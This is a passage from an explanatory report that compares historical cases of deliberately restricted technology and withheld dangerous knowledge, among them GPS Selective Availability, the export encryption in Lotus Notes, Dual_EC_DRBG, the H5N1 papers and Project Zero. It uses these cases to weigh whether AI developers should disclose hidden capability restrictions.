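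| Product | What the restriction reduced | Did users know it existed? | Could they tell when it affected them? | Did they know its size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, 1990–2000 | Accuracy of the civilian signal | Yes | Yes; it was normally on for all civilian users | Yes; a published limit of about 100 metres |
| US satellite images of Israel, since 1998 | Visible detail | Yes | Yes; it covered every image of the area | Yes; 2 metres, then 0.4 metres |
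| Lotus Notes, International Edition, 1996 | Protection against the US government | Yes, if they followed the announcement | Yes; it came with the edition | Yes; 24 of 64 key bits |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator, 2006–2014 | Unpredictability, as critics suspect | No | No | No |
| Adobe Photoshop CS, 2004 | Ability to open images of banknotes | Not until a customer complained | Yes; a warning appeared | No |

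### GPS Selective Availability

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of satellites run by the US military. A receiver times the radio signals from at least four of them, converts the times into distances, and calculates its position.

GPS's designers expected the military signal to be accurate to about 10 metres and the civilian one to about 100. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller difference. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the Joint Chiefs of Staff responded in the late 1970s by recommending that civilian accuracy be limited to 300 to 500 metres. The Defense Department first chose 500 metres, then announced in June 1983 that the limit would be 100. It began enforcing the limit on March 25, 1990, with a technique called Selective Availability.

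The satellites introduced errors by varying the timing of their clocks, and they could also broadcast slightly wrong information about their orbits. Military receivers had keys that let them remove both kinds of error. *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a US government briefing, adds that the error changed in a way that prevented users from quickly averaging it out.

The government described this openly. The *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Signal Specification* (1995), the official description of the civilian service, defines Selective Availability as a way to deny full accuracy to unauthorised users. It also commits the government to giving at least 48 hours' notice of any planned disruption in peacetime. An annex, the *Standard Positioning Service Performance Specification* (1995), limits horizontal error to 100 metres for 95% of the time and 300 metres for 99.99% of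 the time, and vertical error to 156 metres for 95% of the time.

Each satellite also broadcast an estimate of its own accuracy that took Selective Availability into account. It sent a whole number $N$ from 0 to 15. For values from 6 to 14, the number meant that the measured distance to that satellite was accurate to no better than

$$X = 2^{N-2}\ \text{metres},$$

so a 7 meant 32 metres. A 15 meant that there was no prediction and that civilians used the satellite at their own risk. A ship's navigator could therefore know the general limit in advance, and the receiver got an updated warning as it worked. The military kept secret the keys needed to calculate the exact error at each moment.

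Civilians found a way around the restriction without those keys. In differential GPS, a reference station at a precisely known location compares its measured distance to a satellite with the true distance. Suppose the satellite's deliberate error is $s$, the station's other errors are $n_r$ and a nearby user's are $n_u$. The station finds the total $s + n_r$ and broadcasts it. The user subtracts this from a measurement with error $s + n_u$, which leaves

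$$(s + n_u) - (s + n_r) = n_u - n_r.$$

The deliberate error cancels out because both receivers get it from the same satellite at about the same time. The government's annex lists a relative accuracy of 1 metre between two receivers under those conditions.

The National Research Council found that differential receivers cost several hundred dollars more than ordinary ones. Private correction services also charged fees. Meanwhile, the Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were building public networks to correct the errors that another part of the government was introducing. The armed forces turned the restriction off during the Gulf War and the early operations in Haiti because too few of their own troops had military receivers.

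In 1995 the National Research Council recommended immediately setting the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals to zero. Lopez, who covered the study for the aviation press, quoted its warning that the practice "sustains foreign doubts" about America's commitment to GPS as a global service. Disclosing the size of the error had not removed these doubts, because foreign users still depended on a government that could change it.

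The White House's *1996 GPS Policy* (1996) required the president to review the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals every year from 2000. Clinton ended the degradation at midnight on May 1, 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he cited threat assessments that found the change would have minimal impact on national security, and said the military had shown it could deny GPS signals in a particular region instead.

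Existing receivers improved within minutes, with no modification. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a government page, compares a full day of measurements from before and after the change at a fixed station in Kentucky. With the deliberate error, 95% of positions fell within 45.0 metres, compared with 6.3 metres without it. The station used high-quality equipment, and *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) told ordinary users to expect 10 to 20 metres or better. The Kentucky data also show that the published figure of 100 metres was a limit rather than the typical error, so a user who relied on it alone would have overestimated the loss of accuracy at that station.

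The satellites could still add the error. In 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. According to the official page *Selective Availability*, this removed a source of uncertainty that had worried civilian users, even though the government had said it would never use the feature again.

The arrangement resembles Anthropic's two releases of one model, in that the same satellites served everyone and approved users could get full performance. It also shows that a government can publish the size of a restriction without releasing the keys that lift it. The workaround relied on a surveyed location and a radio link, and anyone with a surveyed location could have measured the error without the official figure.

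The comparison with GPS fails because a model's lost abilities are harder to measure. A GPS error is a single distance in metres, which a surveyor can check against a known point on the ground. There is no agreed list of a model's abilities, and the only equivalent of the known point is an unrestricted version, which usually only the developer has. A single figure could also mislead badly, since the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5's fallback model varies so much between hacking tests. Notifying users is also harder, because a classifier affects only some requests, whereas Selective Availability degraded the signal for every civilian.

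### Satellite images of Israel

Commercial satellite images have a similarly simple measure of quality, ground sample distance, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller distance means more detail.

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which lets US agencies license companies to collect or distribute satellite images of Israel only if the images are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources. In a briefing for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which licenses the satellites, Brothers (2020) explains that this means foreign commercial sources. The resolution limit had been 2 metres since 1998.

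Satellite companies complied with the Kyl-Bingaman restrictions by lowering the resolution of their images of Israel. The operator of the IKONOS satellite went from 1-metre to 2-metre pixels, each covering four times as much ground, according to *Kyl-Bingaman Restrictions on Imaging Israel*, a page by the analysis site GlobalSecurity.org. The site's analysts were studying the Israeli nuclear centre at Dimona, and they could still answer some of their main questions. Because they knew the resolution, they could also judge which questions the images were too coarse to answer.

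The limit incidentally hindered archaeologists. Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, describes how he and his late colleague Andrea Zerbini campaigned against it because it affected their project's work in the region. They could argue against a number and a legal test that were both published. The law allowed US companies to match foreign ones, so the dispute was about what foreign companies were selling.

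In July 2020 the government accepted that the old resolution limit was out of date. The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) states that foreign sources were "readily and consistently" selling images of Israel at 0.4 metres. The department changed the limit to match, which allowed 25 pixels in an area previously covered by one.

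The correction came 22 years after the government set the 2-metre limit. A public rule can thus stay in force long after its basis has weakened if an agency must make a formal finding before changing it. Payload, a space news site, reports that NOAA lifted all its resolution limits in August 2023 except the one over Israel. Michigan Public (2023) quotes the satellite analyst Matt Korda pointing out that the US has no such limit for its own territory.

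An AI developer could adopt a similar test and relax a restriction once other models openly offer the same ability. This would give outsiders a specific claim to challenge. But the Department of Commerce only had to compare pixel sizes within a known border. A developer would have to decide whether another model was equally good at a task such as planning a virology experiment, and experts could reasonably disagree about that comparison and about which tasks belong to the restricted subject.

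### Export-grade encryption and Lotus Notes

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker who tries every key must test about 1.1 trillion for a 40-bit key ($2^{40}$) and about 18 quintillion for a 64-bit key ($2^{64}$).

In the 1990s, US export rules generally limited mass-market encryption sold abroad to 40-bit keys, which intelligence agencies could break much more easily than the longer keys Americans could use at home. The limit was public, and software companies often sold a separate international edition. HCL Software's *The evolution of Notes RSA key sizes* still lists the domestic and international key lengths for early versions of Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared documents. Version 2.1, for example, generated 512-bit keys for domestic users and 380-bit keys for international ones.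 These keys were for a different kind of encryption, so their lengths can't be compared with the 40-bit limit.

Lotus wanted to give foreign customers better protection against ordinary attackers while still satisfying the US government. Ray Ozzie, whose company developed Notes, described the solution at a security conference in San Francisco on January 17, 1996. The announcement, reposted in *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996), says the International Edition of Notes would use 64-bit keys but give the government exclusive access to 24 of the bits.

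The program chose a random 64-bit key for each message. It then encrypted 24 bits of that key so that only the government could read them, and attached the result to the message. Everyone else had to search all $2^{64}$ keys, while the government had to search only

$$\frac{2^{64}}{2^{24}} = 2^{40}.$$

The government's search was therefore about 16.8 million times easier. *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996), a mailing-list post, reproduces Lotus's explanation of the method, in which the company said it still opposed the regulations that made the arrangement necessary. Customers could learn what Lotus had weakened, by how much, for whose benefit and why.

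The disclosure gave other attackers little help, because they still lacked the government's private key. Its wording mattered more. A description quoted in Cordian (1998) opens with an assurance that every version of Notes uses the full 64-bit key, and explains the government's advantage only afterward. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the first would have misunderstood the product.

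Some customers may have missed the explanation. Adam, writing on a cryptography mailing list, recalled news that a foreign government had adopted Notes and only later realised that the US could read its mail with a 40-bit search. He thought it was Sweden's government but put a question mark after the name, so his recollection is weak evidence about that case. Still, a conference speech probably did not reach every buyer, and a disclosure in a system card of several hundred pages can also be missed.

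Weak export modes also outlived the policy that created them, because programs kept supporting them to stay compatible with older software. In 2015, researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that still let attackers force many websites and browsers to use export-grade encryption. By then, few of the people at risk would have had any reason to know that these modes existed. The 1990s rule had been public, but that did not help them because nobody had kept track of where the weakened versions remained.

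An open-weight model could similarly stay in use long after its developer dropped the restriction, especially if other companies had built products on it. The likely harm is different, however, because weak encryption exposes its user to attack, while a model that knows little about viruses mostly fails to help. A hospital or software company could still be harmed if it relied on the missing ability. The Lotus engineers could also calculate from the design exactly how much they had weakened the encryption, but nobody can do this for a model that has unlearned a subject.

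### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption programs make their keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. Companies around the world use standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in a 2006 standard. Kelsey (2014), in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, says the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, supplied the generator.

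The cr.yp.to blog (2014) cites two independent studies by cryptographers from early 2006 that found the generator defective. The studies were public, but they described a technical flaw. Neither NIST nor the NSA told users that anyone might have weakened the generator on purpose.

In September 2013, news organisations reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reports that, according to the documents, the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard, and that the agency allegedly introduced weaknesses into the generator. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a history of the affair, quotes NIST's more cautious reference to concerns that the generator "might contain a weakness" that would let attackers predict its output.

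That same month, NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator. It removed the generator from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015. NIST (2014) says the concerns also led it to review how it develops all its cryptographic standards. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, an outside committee examined that process and concluded that NIST had too little in-house expertise in some areas and had trusted the NSA too much. Kelsey, who works at NIST, acknowledged that the agency had many reasons to reject or change the generator.

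Computerworld reports that the leaks cast doubt on the integrity of NIST's whole process, not just the one generator, and hurt its reputation among cryptographers. In its reply to the reviewers, NIST (2015) repeats their finding that an open process with the public's trust is of "paramount importance". Kostyuk and Landau (2022) set out to explain why NIST nonetheless remains a successful international supplier of strong cryptography. Its quick withdrawal of the generator and its public review may have helped, but NIST also had a long record and few obvious replacements.

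Dual_EC_DRBG is suspected of having given the US government an advantage similar in kind to the one it had with Lotus Notes, but in secret. A foreign company that disliked the Lotus arrangement could buy something else, but a company could use Dual_EC_DRBG for seven years without being told that it had such a choice to make.

As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the output of a secretly weakened model looks normal, which is the most troubling feature the two cases share. Companies that build products on the model would pass the weakness on to their customers without knowing it. The loss of trust could also spread in the same way, as it did among some safety researchers after Fable 5's launch. But the NSA's suspected motive was to read other people's communications, whereas a developer that weakens answers about dangerous subjects is withholding help. The reaction to Dual_EC_DRBG therefore probably overstates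 how angry users would be about a safety measure. People were also reacting to secrecy and suspected sabotage together, so the case can't show how much damage the secrecy did by itself.

### Photoshop's banknote detection

In January 2004, a customer complained in an online forum that Photoshop CS, a new version of Adobe's image editor, behaved strangely when opening a picture of a $20 bill. Adobe then admitted that it had added software to detect banknotes. CBS News reports that the company had left this out of the product's instructions at the request of international bankers.

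The software came from a group of central banks. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) says the heads of the central banks of the G10, a group of wealthy countries, authorised its development in May 2000. That announcement came on March 9, 2004, two months after the customer's complaint. An Associated Press story quoted by Blogcritics attributes the secrecy to fears that counterfeiters would try to defeat the system.

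Adobe had expected customers to find out. Kevin Connor, who managed the product, told reporters that the average consumer would never encounter the feature and that it had not seemed worth communicating. But in an internal email on January 7, Connor (2004) wrote that the online outcry had taken "a little longer than I expected". He already had prepared answers for journalists and callers, but none suitable for an internet forum.

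The block also stopped legitimate work. The Register (2004) describes a designer, Jason Sheldon, who had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes but still could not open them in Photoshop. The software could not recognise his permission, and Adobe's support staff first told him that he shouldn't be scanning banknotes at all.

According to the Associated Press' *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* (2004), the security specialist Bruce Schneier praised the technology, but Gene Spafford of Purdue University said Adobe should have told its customers about it prominently. Spafford also wondered how closely Adobe had been allowed to study code it had not written. Bradner (2004) asked what else the company was keeping secret, a question people also asked about NIST after discovering one hidden measure.

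The central banks kept the scheme secret only briefly, and it continued after it was exposed. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that Adobe promised within days to explain the feature on its website. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* now states that the program prevents customers from opening detailed images of banknotes, and names the group that requested this. The banks remained guarded about other companies. *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a confidential draft dated November 2008, gives an agreed description of the participating manufacturers and instructs its readers to make no other comments about any company. Adobe's continued use of the system suggests that the company and the banks still thought it worth having after it became public, though it does not prove that the system stops counterfeiters.

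Photoshop's counterfeiting check is a small case, but it is the closest one here to a modern classifier. It inspected what the user was doing and blocked a forbidden class of work, and it also blocked some innocent users. Adobe hid the general rule but showed users when it applied. *Adobe Anti-Counterfeiting* (Pallatto, 2004) reports that Photoshop displayed a warning about counterfeiting when it blocked an image. With Fable 5's hidden safeguards, Anthropic published the rule but concealed when it applied.

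Adobe's secret was short-lived because Photoshop displayed a warning. One person could discover the restriction by scanning a $20 bill, and anyone else with a scanner could repeat the test. If Photoshop had instead opened the picture and slightly blurred it, customers might have blamed their scanners. Someone testing a language model for a hidden restriction has no equivalent single input to try.

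## What do other fields reveal when they withhold dangerous knowledge?

Researchers and governments have often told the public that they were withholding dangerous knowledge. A journal can state that it has left a genetic sequence out of a paper, and a security team can announce that it has found a flaw in a phone without explaining the flaw. Outsiders then have to take someone's word for how dangerous the missing information is, because they can't test it themselves.

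### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. H5N1 rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them. Scientists had not known before then whether it could adapt to spread among mammals.

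Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes five and a half weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On November 21 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the full methods and data.

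Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, explained in *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish* that the board wanted his journal to delete details of the methods and the specific mutations. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September and then to journalists, so the board could still try to protect the details but could no longer hide the result.

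The government announced the recommendation on December 20. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research, gave the papers' main conclusion in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) and said the board wanted to remove details that could help someone repeat the experiments. It also said the recommendations were not binding. The public therefore knew what the papers were about, why experts were worried, what kind of information they wanted to withhold and who would decide.

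Nature's editor, Philip Campbell, called the recommendations "unprecedented" but said he recognised the motive. The team that submitted the Science paper disagreed with the board but sent the journal a revised version, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

In February 2012, both teams presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a World Health Organization meeting. They then revised their manuscripts, and the NSABB met again on March 29 and 30. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

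The majority had concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also had new evidence that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. And they worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information they needed, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

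The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately. They understood it to show that the altered viruses spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted it would help surveillance, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. All 18 voters had access to the same manuscript and could question its author, yet they disagreed about what his virus could do.

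Before the board reversed its recommendation, the manuscripts had changed and the board had received new data and a classified security briefing. The reversal therefore does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong.

Both sides agreed that there was still no secure way to share the details with only the people who had a legitimate need for them, such as scientists monitoring flu outbreaks. The government had said in December that it was working on a system, but it still had none in place by the end of March. The board described a "critical need" for one and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. The journals published the papers in May and June, which made the details available to everyone, and the board still had no way to restrict the next dangerous result to the people who needed it.

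### Botulinum "type H"

Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health faced the same problem in October 2013. They had found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, in bacteria from a sick baby. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxin, which contains antibodies that block the poison, and the US government stockpiles it in case of an attack. Seven types of the toxin were already known, each with an antitoxin, but the team reported that none of these antitoxins worked against the new type, which it called type H.

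The Journal of Infectious Diseases normally requires authors to place gene sequences in a public database. At the authors' suggestion, it made an exception for a new botulinum toxin. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that the journal planned to publish the sequence once someone developed an antitoxin. Readers knew what was missing, why the authors had withheld it and what would lead to its release.

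Other researchers could not check whether the toxin was as dangerous as its discoverers believed. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Germany, asked for the sequence. He told NPR that Arnon had suggested he search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories recognise patients poisoned by the new toxin. In a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) pointed out that a combination of existing antitoxins had protected mice in the team's own experiments. He thought this supported the less alarming explanation that the toxin was mainly a hybrid of types A and F.

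The government had trouble getting access too. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacteria in 2011, to test whether the stockpiled antitoxin would work, but didn't receive them until January 2014. By December the CDC had found that the existing antitoxin protected mice, a result that NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) made public. If the CDC had received the bacteria in 2011 and taken the same eleven months, it would have known this before the first papers came out.

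The team had promised to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed. The government already had one in its stockpile, but the CDC needed the bacteria that Arnon's department was keeping to show that it worked. Correcting the claim was delayed mostly because the team refused to share the bacteria with qualified laboratories, even though it could have done so without publishing anything.

Withholding the sequence caused a separate delay, because the sequence would have shown other botulinum specialists that the toxin was a hybrid. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists published the sequence in December 2014, after learning of the CDC's early results. The CDC's full paper followed in June 2015. CIDRAP's *Study: Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought* covers that paper and a commentary by Paul Keim, a former NSABB chair, who wrote that other scientists had been forced to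 work out the sequence again from the bacteria.

Keim thought the journal was right to warn of the danger while leaving out the sequence. But he argued that the team could have sent the sequence confidentially to other laboratories under a legal agreement. He proposed giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a deadline for its release, so that researchers couldn't use secrecy against academic rivals.

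The public was also misinformed about who had approved the secrecy. An editorial in the journal said a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the Department of Health and Human Services that officials had never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department admitted it had wrongly told journalists that federal agencies wanted the secrecy. This misled any readers who had accepted the claim because the government seemed to support it.

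In *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, Pellett, Tepp and colleagues (2016) confirmed with purified toxin that existing antitoxins neutralised it. But in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, which Arnon co-wrote, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) cited evidence that neutralising the toxin took about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin as neutralising ordinary type A, and warned that one vial might not be enough for some patients. The first papers had exaggerated a real weakness in the antitoxins, and scientists could only establish how large it was once several laboratories had the material.

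An AI developer could make the same mistake about a dangerous ability if nobody else can test the unrestricted version. AISI and SecureBio had the kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra that the CDC spent more than two years trying to get from California.

In an editorial published alongside the original papers, NSABB member David Relman supported the team's approach but warned against using it casually or often. He thought scientists were "inadequately served by just two options", publishing everything or having the government classify it.

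### The Smyth Report and nuclear classification

A government that classifies information can also tell the public where the secrecy begins. On August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Army released an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report covered the physics of nuclear fission, the organisation of the project and the general methods of producing material for a bomb. Smyth left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, and did not mention implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb.

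General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in the foreword that the report contained all the relevant scientific information the government could then release without harming national security. He warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission could face severe penalties. The report thus showed the public what the government considered safe to release, and showed the project's scientists what they could discuss.

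Smyth and his reviewers worked from written rules. One reason to allow a fact into the report was that a small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Keeping such a fact secret would have gained little time. The explosions had already revealed the most valuable piece of information, that a bomb could work.

Critics objected that the report would help other countries build an atomic bomb. Soviet publishers quickly produced a Russian translation, but the Soviet Union also had spies inside the American project, so it is hard to say how much the report contributed to the Soviet bomb.

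In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress defined a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. Information in this category is secret from the moment someone creates it until the government declassifies it. The Department of Energy publishes a list of the facts declassified since 1946, with the year of each decision, and a federal regulation lists broad areas that officials should presume to be classified or unclassified. The detailed guides that officials use are often secret.

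A government can disclose the size of its weapons stockpile without explaining how the weapons work. In 2010 the US government announced that it had held 5,113 nuclear warheads in September 2009. Foreign governments and arms-control experts could use that number, but it would not help anyone build a warhead.

A physicist can use the published nuclear categories to judge in advance whether a project is likely to involve restricted information. Safety researchers had no comparable guide to Fable 5's hidden safeguards. But nuclear rules cover a fairly narrow technology that the government developed largely by itself. Ordinary biology and programming overlap much more with their dangerous uses, so a published boundary for AI would leave more borderline cases.

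### Invention secrecy orders

The US patent system discloses almost nothing except a number about the inventions it keeps secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office lets defence agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency decides that publication would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it.

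The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, obtains the yearly totals through public-records requests and posts them online. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at once. The public can therefore see how common the practice is and whether it is growing, but not which inventions it covers.

Even a precise total is hard to interpret. It could rise because inventors produced more dangerous technology, because agencies became more cautious, or because they kept renewing old orders. If an AI developer announced only the number of abilities it had restricted, its users would have the same difficulty. They would also struggle to compare developers, because two developers might divide the same subject into different numbers of abilities.

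The patent office tells inventors when a secrecy order applies to their application, and the law allows them to claim compensation. The public learns much less, so another inventor may spend years on the same idea without knowing that the government has already made it secret.

### Software flaws and Project Zero

Security researchers have a lot of practice deciding when to release dangerous details. If a researcher publishes a software flaw immediately, attackers may use it before the developer can fix it. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the developer and keeps the details secret until a fix is ready. But without public pressure, the developer can take as long as it likes.

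Google's researchers followed the practice for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, explains that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now gives developers 90 days. If a developer releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a fix is about to be released.

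One objection is that publishing an unrepaired flaw endangers users. Google Project Zero replies that each report usually describes only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. The team has an interest in defending its policy, but it also reports that, by July 2025, it had published without a repair in 95 of 2,131 cases.

That month Project Zero began announcing flaws much earlier. Under the trial policy described by Willis (2025), within about a week of reporting a flaw it names the company or project that received the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end. It doesn't give technical details or indicate how serious the flaw is.

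Willis wanted to shorten a delay that users rarely see. After a chip company fixes a flaw in its software, phone makers have to add the fix to their own products, and then owners have to install it. With an early notice, phone makers know to ask the chip company about a coming fix.

Willis expected the notices to draw attention to unrepaired flaws but called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He argued that all complex software has flaws, so learning that one exists is "neither surprising nor alarming". He accepted that some companies would get unwelcome publicity and no benefit, because they didn't rely on other companies to pass on their repairs. The security specialist Bruce Schneier said he had mixed feelings about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

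Leaving out severity makes the notices harder to use. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 unrepaired flaws that were still within the deadline, 33 of them in Apple products. Nearly all the Apple flaws were in code that handles images. The team may simply have been studying that code that autumn, but a customer could conclude that Apple's software was unusually weak. Google also competes with several of the companies on the list, although it reports flaws in its own products too. Five of the six reports that had passed their deadline without a repair concerned Android or Pixel phones.

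After 15 months, the published figures show no clear improvement in how quickly developers repair flaws. By November 3, the deadline had passed for 46 flaws reported in 2026, and developers had repaired 37 of them (80%) within 90 days. For reports from the trial's first year, listed in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025), the figure was 24 of 38 (63%), excluding one report closed without a repair. In the ten years before the trial, it was about 85%. The team studies different products each year, so the early drop and later rise are weak evidence of the notices' effect.

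These figures also measure only the first repair, while the policy mainly aims to speed up the steps that follow. Project Zero tries to record when the first user's device was known to be protected, but that date was "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 repaired flaws in the 2026 list and 19 of the 37 in the 2025 list. The trial has shown that a security team can keep publishing such notices on schedule, but not whether the notices protect users sooner. The lists also don't record whether any attacker used a notice.

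Project Zero handles sharing very differently from what the NSABB wanted. By default, it does not give details early to other organisations affected by a flaw, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It can refuse because everyone will get the details within a few months, whereas flu researchers in 2012 had no set date by which they would receive the withheld details.

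AI developers could copy the early notice more easily than the deadline. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once users install the repair, but a model's knowledge of how to cause an epidemic stays dangerous, so there may never be a safe date for publishing the details of some restrictions. People would also learn more from a notice about a model than from one about a flaw, because they already assume that large programs have flaws but often cannot guess which abilities a developer has restricted.

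### Comparison of the cases

| Case | Existence of the secret | Topic | Severity | Detail | Who decides | When the secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Public | Public | Described publicly; experts disagreed | Methods and mutations withheld at first | Authors and journals, with non-binding government advice | At publication in May and June 2012 |
| Botulinum type H, 2013–2014 | Public | Public | Public, but exaggerated | Gene sequence withheld | Authors, with the journal's consent | Planned for when an antitoxin existed; FDA scientists published the sequence in December 2014 |
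| US nuclear secrets | Public | Broad categories public | Some figures public, such as the number of warheads in 2009 | Secret | The government | When the government declassifies a fact |
| Invention secrecy orders | Yearly total public | Secret | Secret | Secret, except from the inventor | Patent office, at an agency's request | When the government lifts or stops renewing the order |
| Coordinated disclosure without a deadline | Usually secret until the repair | Usually secret until the repair | Usually secret until the repair | Secret until the repair | Researcher and developer, with the developer setting the pace | When a repair is ready |
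| Project Zero since July 2025 | Public within about a week | Company and product public | Secret until the details come out | Secret at first | Project Zero, under a published rule | 30 days after a timely repair, otherwise normally at 90 days |

Severity is the hardest of these facts to disclose reliably. The researchers who reported type H had the toxin in their own laboratory and still misjudged its severity, and the NSABB's members could not agree about Fouchier's virus after reading his full manuscript. Project Zero avoids the problem by leaving severity out of its early notices and later publishing enough detail for others to judge severity themselves.

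## Should developers tell the public, or does telling help attackers?

Most arguments about disclosing a capability restriction apply strongly to only some of the information a developer could disclose. Announcing that a restriction exists gives attackers little help, but notifying users each time it takes effect may help attackers considerably. Publishing how much ability the model lost can help the public judge a danger, but it may also show thieves how much the unrestricted version is worth.

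### Users rely on answers and pay for them

*Behold Mythos!* says Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Under Anthropic's hidden safeguard, customers with flagged requests would have paid full price for weakened answers and might have based further work on them.

Hidden weakening can also affect customers whose requests the system never flags. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) describes how a market can fail when one side knows more than the other. Used-car owners know whether their cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer less for every car and the owners of good cars decline to sell. Similarly, customers who can't tell a weakened answer from a full one may come to trust the whole product less.

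Users can test a model and learn roughly how far to trust it, but their experience becomes a poor guide if the developer secretly lowers the quality of only some answers. This is true even if the developer never guaranteed the quality of any answer and ordinary training already shapes answers in ways users can't see.

Customers who know that a model is restricted can choose another product, and those who also know how much it is restricted can judge whether it is worth the price. They can tell whether to rely on a particular answer only if they see a notice at the time of use.

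### Experiments and benchmarks

Unseen degradation can produce false scientific results. Suppose a researcher uses a model to carry out tasks with two methods, A and B, and wants to know which works better. Let $D$ be the true difference in average score, $d$ the number of points that the restriction takes off each affected task, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ the shares of tasks affected under each method. The researcher will measure

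$$D - d\,(q_A - q_B).$$

If method A is 5 points better than method B, but the restriction lowers scores by 20 points on 30% of A's tasks and only 5% of B's, the measured difference is zero. The researcher would wrongly conclude that A has no advantage.

If a developer discloses only that a restriction exists, researchers know that their results may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. If the developer also estimates how much traffic is affected, researchers can put a limit on the error. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that share were the same everywhere, an average score would fall by at most 0.03 percentage points, even if every affected answer failed completely. However, Anthropic expected the effect to fall mostly on a few organisations, so the error could be larger for someone who works on training language models.

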